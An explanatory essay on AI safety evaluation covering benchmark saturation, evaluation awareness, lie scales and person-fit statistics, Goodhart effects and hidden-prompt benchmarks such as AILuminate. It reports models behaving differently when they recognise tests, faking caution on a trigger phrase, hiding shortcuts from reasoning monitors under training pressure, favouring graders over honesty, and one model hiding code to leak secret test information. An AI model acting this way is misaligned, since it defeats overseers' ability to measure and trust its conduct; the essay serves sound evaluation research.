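Safety benchmarks saturate too. In data from Spagliardi and colleagues, 67 of 77 models gave safe responses to more than 95% of the 1,000 prompts in Anthropic's Red Team set. Their ability estimates from item response theory still spanned nearly five units. Much of that spread probably comes from the S-shaped curve that relates ability to the chance of a safe response, because scores of 95.7% and 99.9% are 3.8 units apart in log-odds. The gap between those scores matters in practice, since it means 43 unsafe responses per 1,000 instead of one. But near the top of the scale, a single response can change a model's ability estimate substantially.

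### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Some models mention it in their written reasoning. Researchers look for signs of it in a model's internal activity to find cases the model doesn't mention.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for its automated conduct audits. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviews each conversation, and a judge rates the signs of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the awareness seems to have influenced a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 received such a rating in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

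cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic doesn't report how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A model might behave better because it expects somebody to grade it, or worse because it treats the consequences as fictional. Without knowing which, readers can't correct the audit results.

When a model recognises some tests, its true rate of misconduct can be very uncertain. Suppose auditors find misconduct in 10 of 1,000 conversations, and the model recognised 430 of the others as tests. If awareness prevented all misconduct in those 430, and they were otherwise typical, the true rate is 10 out of 570, or 1.8%. But if the model would have misbehaved in all 430 had it not recognised them, the true rate is 440 out of 1,000, or 44%.

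Researchers can narrow that range by changing the model's awareness and testing it again. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites such an experiment on Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, the process that scores its output, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This shows that the representation affects behaviour in training, but it doesn't show how much the representation raises scores on a conduct test.

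Written reasoning is a less reliable sign. Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, from different stages of training, in situations designed to provoke reasoning about graders. The models wrote about a grader in 30% to 32% of cases but took actions aimed at one in 39% to 42%. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

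Records from ordinary use avoid part of the problem, because ordinary use looks less like a test. In Anthropic's internal use of Mythos 5.1, monitoring detected the model working around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of cases. But that figure excludes any cases the monitoring missed, and ordinary work rarely presents the extreme temptations that auditors can invent.

### What a lie scale for models would need

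Psychologists have long had to deal with false answers on personality tests. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, which they use in clinics and courts, includes validity scales to help detect them. One scale covers minor faults that nearly everybody has, such as occasional anger, and someone who denies them all is probably trying to make a good impression. Another counts answers that very few people in the norming sample gave, and a high count can reveal exaggerated symptoms or random answering. Some questions are also repeated in different words to check whether the answers agree.

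These scales work because psychologists know how people usually answer when they have little reason to lie. No comparable group of honest models exists. The questions would also have to change, since a model that denies ever losing its temper may be telling the truth. It would be better to ask about faults that researchers can check, such as how often the model takes shortcuts in programming. They could then compare its answers with its record.

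The model must also not recognise the scale. Han and colleagues found that models can produce a target score on published questionnaires, so a lie scale for models would need new, secret questions that look like the rest of the test.

A person-fit statistic needs no special questions. It compares someone's pattern of answers with the pattern that item response theory predicts for a person of that ability. Suppose a model of average strictness has a 90% chance of refusing an openly harmful request and a 20% chance of refusing a cleverly disguised one. The chance that it refuses the open request and answers the disguised one is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. Both patterns give a score of one out of two, but the second should make an evaluator suspicious. The statistic adds up the logarithms of such probabilities over the whole test:

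fit = (L − expected L) / SD of L

Here L is the sum of the logarithms for the responses the model gave, and SD is the standard deviation of L. A strongly negative value means the pattern is unlikely for a model of that ability.

Psychologists often check a validity scale by asking people to fake their answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did the same with models, telling them that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible on every question, only in their weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the statistic detected 90% of the models that faked in one category and 97% of those that responded to a trigger. It detected only 35% of those that faked on every question, because a model that is cautious everywhere looks like an ordinary strict model.

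To catch uniform faking, the researchers compared each model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate. Such faking raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 units, which would raise the chance of a safe response from 50% to 84% on a question with a discrimination of 1. The comparison caught 84% of these cases. It works only if there is an honest earlier result, so it can't help with a new model or one that has always faked.

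Even good detection rates can produce many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 models fake in one category, the statistic catches about 45 of them but also flags 95 of the others, so about two thirds of the flagged models were not faking. That is acceptable if a flag only leads to more tests. The models in the experiment followed a simple instruction to be cautious, and the researchers warn that their methods might not catch a model trained to evade them.

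The same data can help detect impersonation, which exam centres prevent by checking identity documents. A company that hosts a model can change it without changing its name, so an old safety result may come from a different model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues correctly identified 13 of 14 models by comparing responses to 500 questions with saved ones.

### Training on the measure

A safety measure can stop working when developers use it in training. This is a case of what economists call Goodhart's law, where a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies and argues that the same problem affects benchmark scores, training rewards and safety metrics, though not always for the same reason. The third-graders who practised for Test B are a human example.

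*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example that Google found by accident, in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, judging by how often related terms appeared. But Google's safety report, which Cheng quotes, found that signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

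If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have seen an improvement, although the model was cheating more often and hiding more of it.

This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any product, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. But the explanation is fairly convincing, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the penalty could not affect the written reasoning. Dragan and Popa say the result illustrates why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

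Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a more general form of the problem. A model may behave well because it has adopted its developer's aims, or because good behaviour earns a high score. These motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. To tell the motives apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between finishing a programming task and keeping a promise to be honest.

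The researchers used models from an early and a late stage of a training run for o3 that included no safety training. The early model broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For the late model, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

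The researchers used choices of programming style to check whether a model late in training was just more easily influenced by documents of any kind. The grader's influence grew during training, while conflicts between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, had much the same effect throughout. This supports their conclusion that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular. But the study covers programming tasks and unfinished versions of one model, so it doesn't show how the released o3 behaves.

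The finding means that a good result on a conduct test may depend on the model expecting a grader to reward good behaviour. Adding more safety tasks to training may not fix this, because a model that acts to satisfy the grader will pass those too. The experiment is a promising kind of conduct test because it uses training to change what the model believes, instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. When the prompt stated the preference, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict as a test.

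Cheating can distort ability tests too. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. A score obtained this way is weak evidence of the ability the task was meant to measure, although it does show some skill at getting around controls.

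### Hidden prompts and outside scrutiny

AILuminate is a conduct benchmark that MLCommons, an industry consortium, released in December 2024. It covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps about 12,000 prompts hidden for official grading and offers developers a practice set of about the same size.

If the two sets are equally hard, the hidden one can serve as a fresh form of the test. A much higher rate of unsafe responses to the hidden prompts would suggest that the developer had trained too closely on the practice set. But hidden prompts can't prevent a model from recognising that it is being tested, or from learning to give whatever answers score well on this kind of question.

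Re-norming a conduct test such as AILuminate makes it stricter as models behave better, whereas re-norming a danger test would make it more lenient as models become more capable. AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", goes to models that respond unsafely to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. The lower grades compare a model with a reference system built from openly available models, and "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe responses as that reference. If the reference fails on 2% of prompts, a model that fails on 1.2% is "Good". If MLCommons switched to a better reference that fails on 0.6%, the same model would drop to "Fair". A buyer still needs the actual failure rate to judge whether a model is safe enough.

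As with FrontierMath, secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The limit for "Excellent" allows about 12 unsafe responses to 12,000 prompts. MLCommons uses language models to judge the responses, and if they wrongly flagged one safe response in 200, they would produce about 60 false alarms, enough to deny the top grade to a perfect model. Outside reviewers could find these fairly easily by reading only the flagged responses. Checking for missed violations takes much more work, because reviewers would have to read about 3,000 unflagged responses without finding a violation to be 95% confident that the judges miss fewer than one per 1,000 responses.

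MLCommons could give a few independent reviewers this access without publishing the prompts. It could also publish old prompts once it has replaced them, so that anyone could look for errors. Comparing developers' results will still be difficult. Ulurmak and Kurban found no broad safety protocol that developers of leading models apply consistently.

The case for secrecy is stronger for tests of dangerous ability, because a good question about weapons, or a correct answer to it, may itself help an attacker. That is a reason to keep the questions secret, but not the thresholds. If Anthropic published the result that would trigger its second biology threshold, an attacker would learn nothing about making a weapon, and outsiders could check whether the company had followed its own rule.
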